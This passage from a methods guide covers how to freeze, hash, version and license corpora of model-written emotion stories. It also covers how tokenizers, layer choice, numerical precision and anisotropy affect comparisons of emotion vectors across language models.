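Once the builders have checked the stories and replaced the bad ones, they can freeze the corpus. They fix the exact texts, give the set a version number and publish a hash, which is a short code that a program computes from a file. The usual kind, SHA-256, has 64 characters, and changing one comma in the file gives a completely different code. Two groups working years apart can therefore use the hash to confirm that they gave their models the same texts, but nobody can recover a lost text from it.

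### Releasing a recipe or releasing the texts

Builders can publish the texts or only a recipe, meaning the prompt, the lists of concepts and topics, and the scripts that generate the stories. With a recipe, other researchers can test whether a finding holds on a fresh set of similar stories. Adding a new model to an existing comparison requires the original texts, because generation is random and the new model would otherwise be tested on different stories from the others.

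Some recipes do return the original texts. *Lit2Vec* (2026), a corpus of chemistry papers, comes as a workflow that rebuilds the corpus by fetching existing papers from public databases. This works as long as the databases keep the papers unchanged, but a recipe for generating stories has no existing texts to fetch.

Hollowell published his 500 neutral dialogues and 300 hand-coded stories as text, but released only a recipe for the 205,200 stories. His 47,274 held-out documents come from four public collections, one of which prohibits redistribution. For these he released a different kind of recipe, a program that rebuilds the set from a fixed random seed, along with a SHA-256 hash of the result. With his follow-up study, he added every story's emotion and topic, and its activations in six Gemma 2 models, but still not its text.

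| What Hollowell released | What others can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral dialogues | Run them through any model | – |
| 300 coded stories | Recheck his coding | Check the other 204,900 stories |
| Finished vectors, all 46 layers of Gemma 2 27B | Redo the correlations and clusters without a GPU | Extract matching vectors from a new model |
| Activations and labels for each story | Resample the stories or leave out topics | Average over different tokens, or test word choice |
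| Story prompt, topics and scripts | Generate an equivalent corpus | Recover the original stories |
| Program and hash for the held-out documents | Rebuild the set and check it | Find out which document changed if the check fails |

This is a good package for checking his results. Before submitting the first paper, he had a fresh session of Claude Opus 4.8 try to refute the main numbers by recomputing them from the released files, and every number it could compute matched. The package is much less useful for extending the results, because a team with a seventh model cannot run it on the stories used for the other six.

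Having the exact texts also makes it possible to reproduce vectors very closely. When Hollowell extracted the Gemma 2 27B vectors again for the follow-up, they matched the earlier ones in all 24 checks, to about nine decimal places, but only he can currently repeat this test.

Hollowell didn't record which revision of each public collection he used for the held-out documents, so if a collection has changed since, the rebuilt file will fail the hash check. The whole file has a single hash, so the check can't show where the difference is. A separate hash for each document would fix this. In the follow-up, he did record the exact revision of all six models.

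Builders who have to withhold texts can still publish hashes of them. If they later get permission to release the texts, anyone can confirm that these are the ones used for the original results. Publishing token ids, however, may reveal the texts. For 723 of the held-out documents, Hollowell released a file with the readable text removed but the token ids left in. Anyone with Gemma's tokenizer can probably turn those ids back into text.

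### Which story corpora are available

Several other projects publish their texts. The table shows what they offered in mid-to-late 2026.

| Corpus | Texts | Access | Stated terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *emo-qwen*, by apathyofthestars | 205,140 stories, 1,192 neutral dialogues | Login, acceptance of conditions, contact details | Research collaboration only |
| *Gemotions* | 171,000 stories, 1,200 neutral dialogues | Database files in the project's repository | None given |
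| Van der Ben and colleagues | Two sets of 1,539 stories | Public code repository | Described as open source |
| *AIPsy-Affect*, by Keeman | 480 short texts | Open download | MIT licence |

Only Keeman's set has both a standard licence and a DOI, a permanent identifier that papers can cite. The MIT licence allows almost any use as long as the copyright notice stays attached. The terms for *emo-qwen* rule out redistribution as a commercial dataset, but leave it unclear whether a researcher may publish a corrected copy. The list of stories that contain a forbidden word is in a separate repository, and the developer gives its address on request, so most users would have to repeat the search. *Gemotions* has no stated terms, so it may be hard to use at a university whose lawyers want written permission.

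### Licences for model-written text

A commercial model wrote Hollowell's stories, and the rules for model-written text are less settled than those for human writing. Anthropic's Commercial Terms, as copied by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, give customers ownership of what Claude writes for them and assign them Anthropic's "right, title and interest (if any)" in it.

The words "if any" matter because there may be no copyright to assign. According to Terms.Law, a legal commentary site, the US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone don't make a person the author of the output. Terms.Law also cites *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a 2025 appeals court decision, for the rule that purely AI-generated work has no US copyright. Licences such as MIT permit uses that copyright would otherwise restrict. If nobody owns copyright in a story, the builders can't use copyright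 to enforce a condition such as attribution. They may still have rights in the parts that people made, such as the labels, edits and documentation. The law in other countries may differ.

Anthropic's contract terms, again as copied by ConductAtlas, forbid customers to use the service to build competing products, including by training competing models. Extracting emotion vectors is a different activity, but someone who downloaded 205,200 stories could fine-tune a model on them. The terms bind the customer, but it's unclear how far they apply to someone else who downloads the customer's files.

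Hollowell attached a notice about Anthropic's terms to the Claude texts he did release, and asked Anthropic to clarify how those terms apply to the full corpus. He lists that request as outstanding on the page for *Gemma Emotion Vectors*. Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the stories would take up around 205 megabytes at about a kilobyte each, less than the 290 or so that the cleaned and raw vectors take up.

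The vectors come with clearer restrictions than the stories. Hollowell interprets Google's terms to mean that vectors computed from Gemma's activations are derivatives of the model, so anyone who shares them must pass on Google's use restrictions. Google claims no rights in text that Gemma writes.

Even the prompt and the hundred topics may not be free to redistribute, because Anthropic published them without a reuse licence. Hollowell reprinted them as quotation under fair use. Builders of a new corpus can avoid most of these problems by writing their own prompt and topics and choosing an open-weight generator whose licence doesn't restrict its output. If people write some of the stories, the manifest should give the terms for each text separately. *Lit2Vec* does this with three licence fields in each record, because its licence information came from three databases.

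### A sample manifest entry

The manifest is a file with one row per text. This invented row describes a story about a nervous character whose neighbor wants to install a fence.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | S-004217 | Names this text permanently; builders never reuse it |
| Concept | nervous | Links to the definition given to the generator |
| Topic | T009, group "neighbors" | Lets researchers balance topics and keep similar ones together |
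| Variant | 2, first person | Separates the stories in a cell |
| Split | construction | Shows whether the text may help build vectors |
| Generator | claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | Gives the dated version, since "Claude" alone covers many models |
| Prompt hash | 7c1e… | Identifies the exact prompt with its blanks filled in |
| Sampling settings | temperature 1.0, limit 400 tokens | Records how random the generation was and where it had to stop |
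| Filters passed | words-3, length-1, judge-2 | Names each check and its version |
| Terms | provider's terms, notice 1 | Says which conditions apply to this text |
| Text hash | e05b… | Confirms that a copy is exact |

For an open-weight generator, the version should include the revision of the weights, and the sampling settings should include the random seed. Even with the same seed, a different graphics card or software version may produce a different story, so these fields record how the text was made but can't guarantee that anyone can regenerate it.

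The filter field lets the builders find the stories affected by a faulty check. For example, if version 3 of the forbidden-word list left out "jittery", they can retest every story that passed only that version. The rows of *emo-qwen* contain more information than most projects record, but they have no field for the filters, the prompt or a hash.

A hash depends on a text's stored bytes, so two texts that look identical on screen can have different hashes. One may have curly apostrophes and the other straight ones, or their lines may end with different invisible characters. These differences can also change how a model splits the text into tokens. The builders should therefore use a single character encoding and line-ending style, and compute the hash from the exact string that researchers will give to the model.

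Hashing the manifest, which lists each text's hash, produces a single code for the whole corpus. Changing any story changes its hash, and therefore the manifest and the code. Researchers can report this code in a paper to specify every text they gave their models.

Reader ratings and error reports will keep arriving after release, so they belong in separate files that refer to texts by identifier. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a 3.1-billion-word corpus of Polish from before 1918, does this on a much larger scale. It comes with a freeze manifest and a list of document identifiers, and each document's split, rights and rate of corrupted text are linked to that list.

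A data card describes the corpus as a whole, while the manifest covers individual texts. The card for the *Library of AI‑Generated Affective Images (LAI‑GAI)*, a set of 847 images for emotion research, includes headings for motivation, provenance, annotation, validation and versioning. The same headings would suit a story corpus. The validation section would report how many people read which stories and how often they disagreed. A section on known faults would list problems such as the vector for "aroused" reflecting only one sense of the word.

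### When to change the version number

Software developers often give releases three-part numbers, such as 1.0.0, with one part each for major changes, minor changes and patches. A corpus can use the same system, with rules strict enough that nobody has to judge whether an edit is important.

| Change | Next version after 1.0.0 |
|---|---|
| Adding, removing or editing a text in an existing set, even by one comma | 2.0.0 |
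| Changing a text's concept, topic or split | 2.0.0 |
| Adding a separate set, such as new scenarios, and leaving the others alone | 1.1.0 |
| Correcting the documentation or adding reader ratings | 1.0.1 |

A program can apply these rules. It computes separate hashes for the stories, the neutral texts and the scenarios, using only the identifiers, concepts, topics, splits and text hashes. If the hash for an existing set has changed, the release needs a new major version number.

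Even a corrected comma needs a new major version, because the builders can't foresee every use of the corpus. Changing one story among the 1,200 for an emotion barely affects the average, but replacing one of twelve scenarios can change a success rate by eight percentage points. The builders can collect corrections and release them together once a year, so that the major number doesn't change every week. Unless they publish a new concept as an optional set that the standard analysis leaves out, it also needs a major version, because it shifts every other concept's vector.

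When the builders withdraw a story, they should keep its row in the manifest, with the version, the reason and the old hash, and give the replacement a new identifier. They should keep earlier versions available so that others can repeat old results. If they have to delete a text entirely, perhaps because it names a real person, the row will still show what is missing.

Researchers shouldn't combine results from different major versions. Suppose model A has a valence correlation of 0.70 on version 1, and model C has 0.69 on version 2. A appears slightly ahead, but if A gets only 0.66 on version 2, C is ahead by 0.03 on the same texts. Running A on both versions reveals the drop of 0.04, but subtracting 0.04 from every other old result would be correct only if the new texts affected all models equally. Rerunning all the models is safer. This is practical for open-weight models because researchers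 can keep old revisions. Hollowell's follow-up, with six models and 205,200 stories, took about 20 hours of accelerator time.

The freeze should also come before anyone sees the main results. An April 2026 entry in the change log for *Amygdala Training Stories* describes fixing a "sign-flip" for "listless", which suggests that the developer edited the stories because the vector pointed the wrong way. Editing texts until the vectors look right is reasonable when the aim is a vector that works for steering, but the vectors can then no longer count as evidence that a model represents the concept.

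### What freezing costs

Any flaw in a frozen corpus affects every study that uses it. If the stories for "terrified" are all about waiting, every model's vector will share the flaw, and the agreement between models will look like evidence that the vectors are correct. Publishing a list of errors helps, but if each group drops different stories, the groups no longer share a corpus. The builders can publish a named subset that excludes the faulty stories and has its own hash, and researchers can report results for both the subset and the full set.

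A second drawback is that researchers gradually adapt their methods to the corpus. Suppose twenty groups each propose an equally good way to choose the layer, and every score on the held-out topics has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of the twenty scores will on average be about 0.019 too high. The group with that score will probably publish, and others will adopt its method.

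The builders can protect against this by keeping some of the test stories private. They might publish ten of twenty held-out topics and keep the other ten, which would give 3,420 private stories in the design with 171 concepts and two stories per cell. Researchers would send their code to a custodian, who would run it and return a score. Somebody has to pay for that work over several years, and outsiders can't check the private stories for faults. Each score also reveals a little about the stories, so the custodian has to limit the number of attempts. If the builders publish hashes of the private stories at the start, anyone could confirm after the stories are released that nobody had changed them.

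The third problem is that developers may train later models on the corpus. DEJAN AI, the company behind *Gemotions*, has put stories on individual public web pages. One page gives the label "irate" under the story, with the emotion's cluster and its position on the valence axis. A model trained on such pages could learn to connect each story directly with its label. If its vectors then separated emotions better than an older model's, this exposure might be the cause.

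The effect may well be small, because a corpus of 34,200 stories contains perhaps seven million tokens, while developers train large models on trillions. But people copy popular datasets, and models memorize repeated text more easily. Models whose training data predates the release are unaffected, so the manifest should include the release date. A login requirement like the one for *emo-qwen* keeps out ordinary web crawlers, but they can still collect any copy that a user posts elsewhere.

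Builders can also add a marker string, a long random code that appears nowhere else. Developers can search their training data for the code and discard any file that contains it, and researchers can test whether a model completes the code from its first half. The marker belongs in a separate field of each data file, because a model would process it as part of the text if it were inside a story. However, a web page that reprints only the story will omit the marker, so a model that can't complete the code may still have trained on the stories.

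A better test is to compare how well an open-weight model predicts the published stories and the private ones, which come from the same generator and design. If a newer model predicts the published stories much better than the private ones and an older model doesn't, the newer model was probably trained on the published stories.

A second corpus with new topics and a different generator helps with all three problems. For future work on other model families, Hollowell recommends running at least one pair of models in each family on both his original stories and another generator's. The second corpus needs its own version number and hash, and it roughly doubles the cost. It is less independent if both generators received Anthropic's prompt, because both may then produce the same stock gestures.

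Once the second corpus is public, developers can train on it too. Builders should therefore release the recipe along with the texts, so that researchers can generate stories no existing model has seen. If a newer model does well on the frozen corpus, researchers can test it on a few thousand fresh stories to see whether it does equally well on texts it can't have memorized.

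## Running one corpus through different models

A frozen corpus gives every model the same characters, but each model splits them into tokens in its own way. The researcher then chooses which tokens and layers to read, what numerical precision to use and how to compare the results. Any of these steps can create a difference that looks like a difference between the models.

### Tokenizers and the 50th token

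Each model family tends to have its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose one tokenizer uses 1.3 tokens per word on a set of stories and another uses 1.6. Skipping the first 49 tokens, as Sofroniew and colleagues did, then leaves out about 38 words for the first model and 31 for the second. If a character opens an eviction notice at the 35th word, only the second model's average includes that moment.

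Tokenizers differ most on names, rare words and punctuation, so the cut-off may also shift more for some concepts than for others. For example, a concept whose stories contain a lot of dialogue could lose fewer words than the rest, and subtracting the grand mean would not correct for that. Hollowell did not have this problem because his six models all come from the Gemma 2 family and share a tokenizer, but anyone who compares families will have it.

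Defining the cut-off in characters is better. The builders can mark the end of the second sentence in each story, by which point the character's state should be clear, and record that position in the manifest. Most tokenizer software can report which characters each token covers, so a short script can find the first token after the mark.

Averaging over tokens also gives extra weight to words that split into several tokens. If one tokenizer keeps "goosebumps" whole and another splits it into three, the word counts three times in the second model's average. Researchers can remove this effect by averaging within each word, then across words. The effect is probably small in a 150-word story, so checking for it in a few hundred stories should be enough.

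### Start tokens and chat formatting

Some tokenizers put a special start token before the text, and others don't. The extra token moves the 50th token by one place, which hardly matters. A bigger problem is the activation at the first token, which in many models is far larger than at any other. Hollowell's average skips the first token along with the rest of the opening, but van der Ben and colleagues describe averaging over all tokens.

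A start token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its activation, B, is the same in every story and adds B/T to the average over a story of T tokens. If the stories for one concept are 100 tokens long and the others are 200, the difference between their averages includes B/100 − B/200 = B/200. If B's norm is 200 times that of an ordinary activation, this term is as large as an ordinary activation but unrelated to the concept. In a model without a start token, the first word may take on the same role, so leaving the first token out of the average is safest in every model.

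Developers train chat models on conversations with special markers around each turn, and base models mostly on plain text. Hollowell gave both kinds of model the same stories as raw text, without chat markers, so formatting can't explain any difference between them. The drawback is that this format differs from that of the conversations the chat models were tuned on.

Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, instead put each Reddit comment from GoEmotions into a request to identify its emotion, using each model's chat format. Before running all seven models, they tried several options on Llama 3.2 1B. For each option, they clustered the activations into 28 groups without using the emotion labels, then scored how well the groups matched those labels (0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). The best layer scored 0.17 with the request and 0.11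 with the raw comment. Neither score is high, but the request clearly changed what the activations reflect, perhaps because the model was preparing an answer about emotion.

Raw text is the better default for stories because it works with both base and tuned models. Scenarios that test a model as an assistant may need the chat format. Some chat formats insert a default system message or today's date, and a script can add the start token twice, once from the chat format and once from the tokenizer. Researchers can catch such differences by saving a hash of the exact token ids each model received.

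### Averaging over a story or reading its last token

Sofroniew and colleagues averaged activations over most of each story, while Jeong used only the last token, as Tagliabue and colleagues did in their main pain results. The last token's activation can reflect the whole text, but it also depends on which token that is. If a story ends with dialogue, one tokenizer may combine the final period and quotation mark into one token, while another may keep them separate. If angry stories end with dialogue more often than calm ones, a last-token "angry" vector will partly represent closing quotation marks, to an extent that differs between models.

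The choice of token position can have a large effect. In the Llama 3.2 1B trial, Iyer and colleagues got a score of 0.17 at the final position and only about 0.04 when they averaged over tokens. This doesn't show that the final position is better for stories, because their comments are short and the final position comes just before the model answers a question about emotion. A story's last sentence may describe something incidental, such as a closing door.

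Averaging after the cut-off therefore seems the better default for stories, while a fixed final position suits short scenarios with identical endings. Researchers can save both summaries in the same run. For a corpus of 34,200 stories, saving one summary per story at each of the 46 layers of Gemma 2 27B takes about 29 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Software that processes stories in batches adds padding tokens to the shorter ones, and both summaries must leave these tokens out.

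### Choosing a layer

Published studies choose layers by very different rules.

| Study | Rule | Resulting depth |
|---|---|---|
| Hollowell | The layer nearest two-thirds of the way through | 65–67% |
| Jeong's earlier study | The middle layer of every model | 50% |
| Jeong | The layer where the emotion vectors have the lowest average cosine | 35–58% |
| Khan and colleagues | The best three-layer window on separate emotion data | 50% and 58% |
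| Iyer and colleagues | The layer whose groups best match the emotion labels | 76–94% |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | All layers, with the peak reported | 31–97% for valence |

Different rules for choosing a layer can give different results for the same model. For the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, Jeong's rule gives a layer 37.5% of the way through, while Iyer and colleagues found their best layer at least 76% of the way through. The two studies used different texts, prompts and criteria, so the "best layer" depends on the whole procedure as well as the model.

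In the earlier study, *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), Jeong chose the middle layer after testing four layers of one model, the 24-layer SmolLM2 1.7B. The average cosine between emotion vectors was 0.96 at layer 6, 0.36 at layer 12, 0.41 at layer 18 and 0.93 at layer 24. Jeong suggested that this pattern might hold for any architecture. The later study tested every layer of twelve models, and the average cosine was lowest well before the middle layer in both Llama generations.

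The later version of the rule is a poor measure of how well a layer separates the emotions. Jeong subtracted the grand mean, so the 21 vectors add up to zero. If they all have the same length, the average cosine over the 210 pairs must be exactly −1/20, or −0.05, whether the emotions are spread out or bunched into two clumps. The average rises above −0.05 only when the lengths differ, so the rule responds to uneven lengths. In the earlier study, Jeong subtracted a neutral average instead, and the rule did measure how much the vectors shared a direction.

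A fixed fraction of depth avoids such problems, and researchers can set it before seeing any results, but the results can still depend on rounding. Two-thirds of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers is 17.33, so Hollowell read the model at layer 17 and planned a check at layer 18. In the base model, the arousal correlation was 0.50 at layer 17 and 0.66 at layer 18. The difference in this correlation between the 2B and 27B base models shrank from 0.168 to 0.012 when he read the 2B model at layer 18 instead of layer 17.

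Picking the best layer for each model inflates the scores, and it inflates noisy ones the most. Suppose two models both have a true arousal correlation of 0.40 at every layer. Random error has a standard deviation of 0.02 in model A and 0.08 in model B, and each model has the equivalent of ten independent layers. On average, the best layer will score about 0.43 in model A and 0.52 in model B. Model B appears to lead by 0.09, though the two are equally good. A model with more layers also has more chances to score high by luck.

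Peaks for different measures may also come from different layers, in which case they don't describe any single layer of the model. On the Gemma stories, van der Ben and colleagues found that Gemma-4-E4B's valence correlation was highest at layer 16 and its arousal correlation at layer 31.

Khan and colleagues reduced the bias in two ways. They averaged each layer's score with those of its two neighbors, so a layer was less likely to be chosen because its own score was high by chance. They also chose the layer without looking at the labels or accuracy of the sentiment task they wanted to study.

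The safest way to compare models is to run every layer and publish the whole curve. If a study needs one number, researchers can average over a band they fixed in advance, such as 60% to 75% of depth. Hollowell recommends a band for arousal. The 60% to 75% band would cover layers 16 to 19 in Gemma 2 2B and 28 to 34 in Gemma 2 27B, so one step of rounding would matter much less. It would miss the valence axis in Gemma-4-E4B, which appears earlier and then fades, but readers would see it on the curve.

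One odd layer can still distort an average. Hollowell found that instruction tuning seemed to make the emotion geometry steadier across the later layers, but the effect disappeared when he left out the final layer of the 27B models. Repeating the calculation with each layer left out in turn would reveal such a case.

### Software and numerical precision

The software libraries researchers use to read activations don't support every model. Jeong used TransformerLens for eight models and Hugging Face's transformers library for the other four. To check that the libraries agreed, Jeong ran the tuned Llama 3.2 3B through both and compared the 21 emotion vectors at one layer. The average cosine was 0.999998, and the similarity tables had a correlation of 0.99999. This check covers only one model, but there is little reason to expect a difference on others if both libraries read the same point in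 the network.

Tools and papers number layers differently, so a researcher could compare the wrong layers by mistake. Layer 11 in TransformerLens is entry 12 in the Hugging Face list, because that list starts with the token embeddings. Hollowell uses layer 0 for the output of the first layer, while Iyer and colleagues use it for the embeddings. In Gemma 2 2B, being off by one layer changed the arousal correlation by 0.16.

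Precision is the number of bits the computer uses to store each number. Two common 16-bit formats are float16, which cannot hold values above 65,504, and bfloat16, which has a far larger range but keeps fewer digits. Hollowell used bfloat16 because float16 gave invalid values at the layer he needed in Gemma 2 27B.

To measure how much accuracy bfloat16 loses, Hollowell ran 40 stories per emotion, plus the neutral texts, in both bfloat16 and the more exact 32-bit format. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of activations was at least 0.99998, and in the follow-up it was at least 0.999994 for all three model sizes. He also found that changing to a newer accelerator shifted stored activations by a few parts in a thousand. On a single accelerator, two ways of running the extraction gave identical results for 6,840 stories.

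These cosines look reassuring partly because any two stories produce fairly similar activations. A cosine of 0.99998 means that two activations differ by about 0.6% of their length. If the averages for two emotions differ by only 5% of that length, the error in one story is about an eighth of the difference the researcher wants to measure. Averaging over 1,200 stories will shrink this error if it is random. Hollowell notes that he hasn't traced the error through to the final vectors, so the reduction is likely but unproven.

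### Why precision mattered so much in Jeong's generated stories

Jeong found far larger effects when measuring the tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B as they wrote their own stories.

| What Jeong changed | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Eight settings at once, same precision | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Only the precision, 8-bit against 16-bit | 0.215 | 0.527 |

The figures are correlations between a model's similarity table before and after the change. The eight settings were the number of prompts, the number of samples, whether word choice was random, maximum length, token position, layer, chat formatting and the baseline. Changing all eight at once left almost no correlation, but Jeong can't tell which ones were responsible. The paper also defines one of the compared runs in two ways, and the figures fit only the definition in which both runs used 16-bit precision.

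If precision really has such a large effect, many comparisons between models are in doubt, because researchers often store large models' weights in 8 or 4 bits to fit them on one graphics card. But Jeong's result may instead come from differences in the text, because a model that generates its own story can produce a different one when its precision changes.

Jeong used greedy decoding, in which the model always adds its highest-scoring token. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a small rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that point may differ. If the 8-bit and 16-bit versions disagreed on one token in a hundred, 72% of the 256-token stories would have diverged by the middle, where Jeong took the reading.

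Two more details of the setup would amplify this effect. Jeong generated ten stories from each of five prompts per emotion, but greedy decoding should return the same story every time, so the fifty stories probably include only five distinct ones. Each story also contributed the activation at a single token, which may be "door" in one version and "the" in the other once the wording has changed. Five such activations per emotion would make a noisy vector even without a change in precision.

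This explanation is an inference, because neither study tested it. The contrast with Hollowell's results supports it only loosely, because he used different models and compared 16-bit with 32-bit precision, not 8-bit with 16-bit. He also measured the cosine between activations, while Jeong correlated tables of similarities between emotion vectors, which are much more sensitive to small errors. Reducing a model to 8 bits could therefore substantially distort the results even when the stories are fixed.

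An experiment with two models could settle the question. Each model would write one set of stories at 16-bit precision and another at 8-bit, and then both versions of the model would read both sets. If the tables match when the two versions read the same stories but differ when one version reads different stories, the stories cause the difference. Researchers would also need a second set of stories written at 16-bit precision, to measure how much the table changes just from using five new stories per emotion.

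Dejan AI's *Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), the paper on the *Gemotions* replication, doesn't fill the gap. The company ran Gemma4-31B at 4-bit precision to fit it on a consumer graphics card, and claims that this did not damage the emotion vectors. It argues that only the model's parameters have reduced precision, not the activations. But the model uses those parameters to compute the activations, so errors in the parameters carry over. The vectors form sensible clusters, but Dejan AI did not compare them with vectors from the full-precision model. The vectors' second component didn't track arousal, and it is unclear whether the model, the stories or the 4-bit precision was the reason.

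Until someone runs that comparison, a shared corpus should specify one precision for running all models, preferably bfloat16. If a model fits in memory only at 8 or 4 bits, researchers can run a smaller model from the same family at both the standard and the lower precision on a few thousand of the frozen stories and report how much the final tables change.

### Comparing the similarity tables

Jeong ran all twelve models at 16-bit precision in the main comparison, which used fixed passages. Jeong scored each pair of models by the rank correlation between their tables of similarities for 210 pairs of emotions. A rank correlation uses only the order of the emotion pairs, from least to most similar.

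| Models compared | Correlation between tables |
|---|---|
| Tuned models from five families (Qwen 2.5, SmolLM2, Llama 3.2, Llama 3.1, Mistral) | 0.74–0.92, average 0.83 |
| Base and tuned versions of one model, same five families | 0.92–0.985 |
| Tuned Gemma-3 1B and the other five tuned models | 0.53–0.63 |
| Base Gemma-3 1B and every other model | 0.17–0.25 |

The two generations of Llama had the highest correlation of any pair of families, 0.92. Jeong calls the first five families mature and concludes that they share nearly the same arrangement of emotions.

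The strength of this evidence depends partly on the number of passages, and the paper gives two accounts of it. One part describes several texts per emotion, while an appendix mentions 21 emotion-labeled passages in total. If the appendix is right, each "emotion vector" comes from one passage. The tables would then show that the models represent the same passages as similar, which is weaker evidence about emotions because the similarity could have other causes.

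Jeong also didn't measure how well tables from the same model agree when they are built from different passages, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between 0.83 and 1 is a real difference. Hollowell measured this for the six Gemma 2 models by resampling each model's stories. Two resampled tables from one model nearly always agreed at 0.9976 or better, while tables from different models agreed at 0.9917 to 0.9964, so the differences between models are real but very small. Hollowell's higher scores don't contradict Jeong's, because the Gemma 2 models belong to one family and were given 1,200 stories per emotion.

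The two studies also calculate their scores with different formulas. Hollowell took the cosine between two tables, which can be high even when their patterns differ. If three similarities are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 in one model and 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in another, the order is reversed and the correlation is −1, but the cosine is 0.96. Subtracting the grand mean largely prevents this because the tables then have both positive and negative entries. With a neutral baseline, most entries may be positive, so only a correlation is reliable.

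### When a model's activations nearly all point the same way

Base Gemma-3 1B had a correlation of only 0.19 even with its own tuned version. Jeong attributes such low values to anisotropy, the tendency of a model's activations to point in similar directions. Jeong measures anisotropy as the average cosine between the activations for twenty unrelated, neutral sentences, such as ones about the day of the week and the capital of France. The average was 0.997 in base Gemma-3 1B and between 0.49 and 0.85 in the ten models from the other families.

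A large component shared by all activations probably spoils the comparison because it is not quite constant. Subtracting the average activation would remove a constant component, but it leaves the variation in this one. In an invented example, each activation has two numbers, a huge one that drifts for irrelevant reasons and a small one that is 1 for unpleasant emotions and −2 for pleasant ones.

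| Emotion | Average activation | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | (1006, 1) | (6, 1) |
| Sad | (994, 1) | (−6, 1) |
| Happy | (1000, −2) | (0, −2) |

Before the subtraction, every pair has a cosine of about 1. Afterward, "angry" and "sad" have a cosine of −0.95, as if they were opposites, because a 0.6% drift in the large number outweighs the number that represents the emotion, which is the same for both.

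Hollowell found a case of this in the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B. He subtracted each model's mean activation, then averaged each emotion probe's readings over 500 neutral dialogues. Across the 171 emotions, the two models' averages correlated at −0.12. The correlation rose to 0.77 when he left out the dimension with the most variance, and to 0.96 when he left out the 21 most variable dimensions. Nobody has tried leaving out dimensions in Gemma-3 1B, but it could show whether a few high-variance dimensions obscure an ordinary arrangement of emotions in that model.

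Jeong first tried rescaling each similarity table by subtracting a constant and dividing by the table's spread. This doesn't help, because it changes neither the order of the entries nor their correlation with another table. Any correction has to come before the cosines are computed. One candidate is the neutral cleanup, which Jeong's main pipeline did not include.

Jeong's rule chose layer 9 for base Gemma-3 1B and layer 15 for the tuned version. Jeong takes this shift as a sign that tuning reorganized the model, but numerical precision may have contributed too. In float16, the base model produced invalid values from about layer 12 of 26 onward, so the rule could only choose among the earlier layers. Jeong recommends repeating the run in bfloat16 or at 32 bits.

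Jeong advises reporting anisotropy with every comparison and distrusting results from models above 0.95. Reporting it is sensible and takes little effort, but the threshold is based on one small model in two versions, so a high value is a better reason to inspect the largest dimensions than to discard the model.

The score for the whole table can also stay high when one part of it changes. Van der Ben and colleagues compared Gemma-4-E4B's layers with CKA, another measure that ignores how the vectors are rotated. Every pair of layers scored at least 0.73, yet the first component's correlation with valence fell almost to zero partway through the model. Researchers who care about valence or arousal should therefore report those correlations separately for each model.

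### Settings to report with every run

The manifest describes the texts, and each run needs a similar record. This invented example is for one model.

| Setting | Example entry | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Version 1.0.0, manifest hash e05b… | Different texts |
| Model | Name, base or tuned, exact revision | A silent update to the weights |
| Input | Raw text, one start token, hash of all token ids | A missing or doubled start token, or an inserted date |
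| Cut-off | Character position from the manifest | Different parts of the story |
| Summary | Average after the cut-off; last token also saved; padding excluded | A mix of two kinds of reading |
| Layers | All 26 saved; layer 0 follows the first layer | Numbering that is off by one |
| Layer rule | Average over 60–75% of depth, fixed before the run | A peak chosen after seeing the results |
| Precision | Bfloat16 parameters and activations, no quantization | Rounding errors or invalid values |
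| Software and hardware | Library versions, accelerator, one model repeated on each machine | Differences between machines |
| Vector construction | Grand mean of 171 concepts; 17 neutral components removed | Different baselines or cleanup |
| Anisotropy | 0.83 on the neutral set, with the largest dimensions listed | Cosines dominated by a few dimensions |
| Comparison | Rank correlation of 14,535 similarities | Scores from different formulas |
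| Agreement with itself | 0.99 between resampled sets of stories | Noise mistaken for a difference between models |
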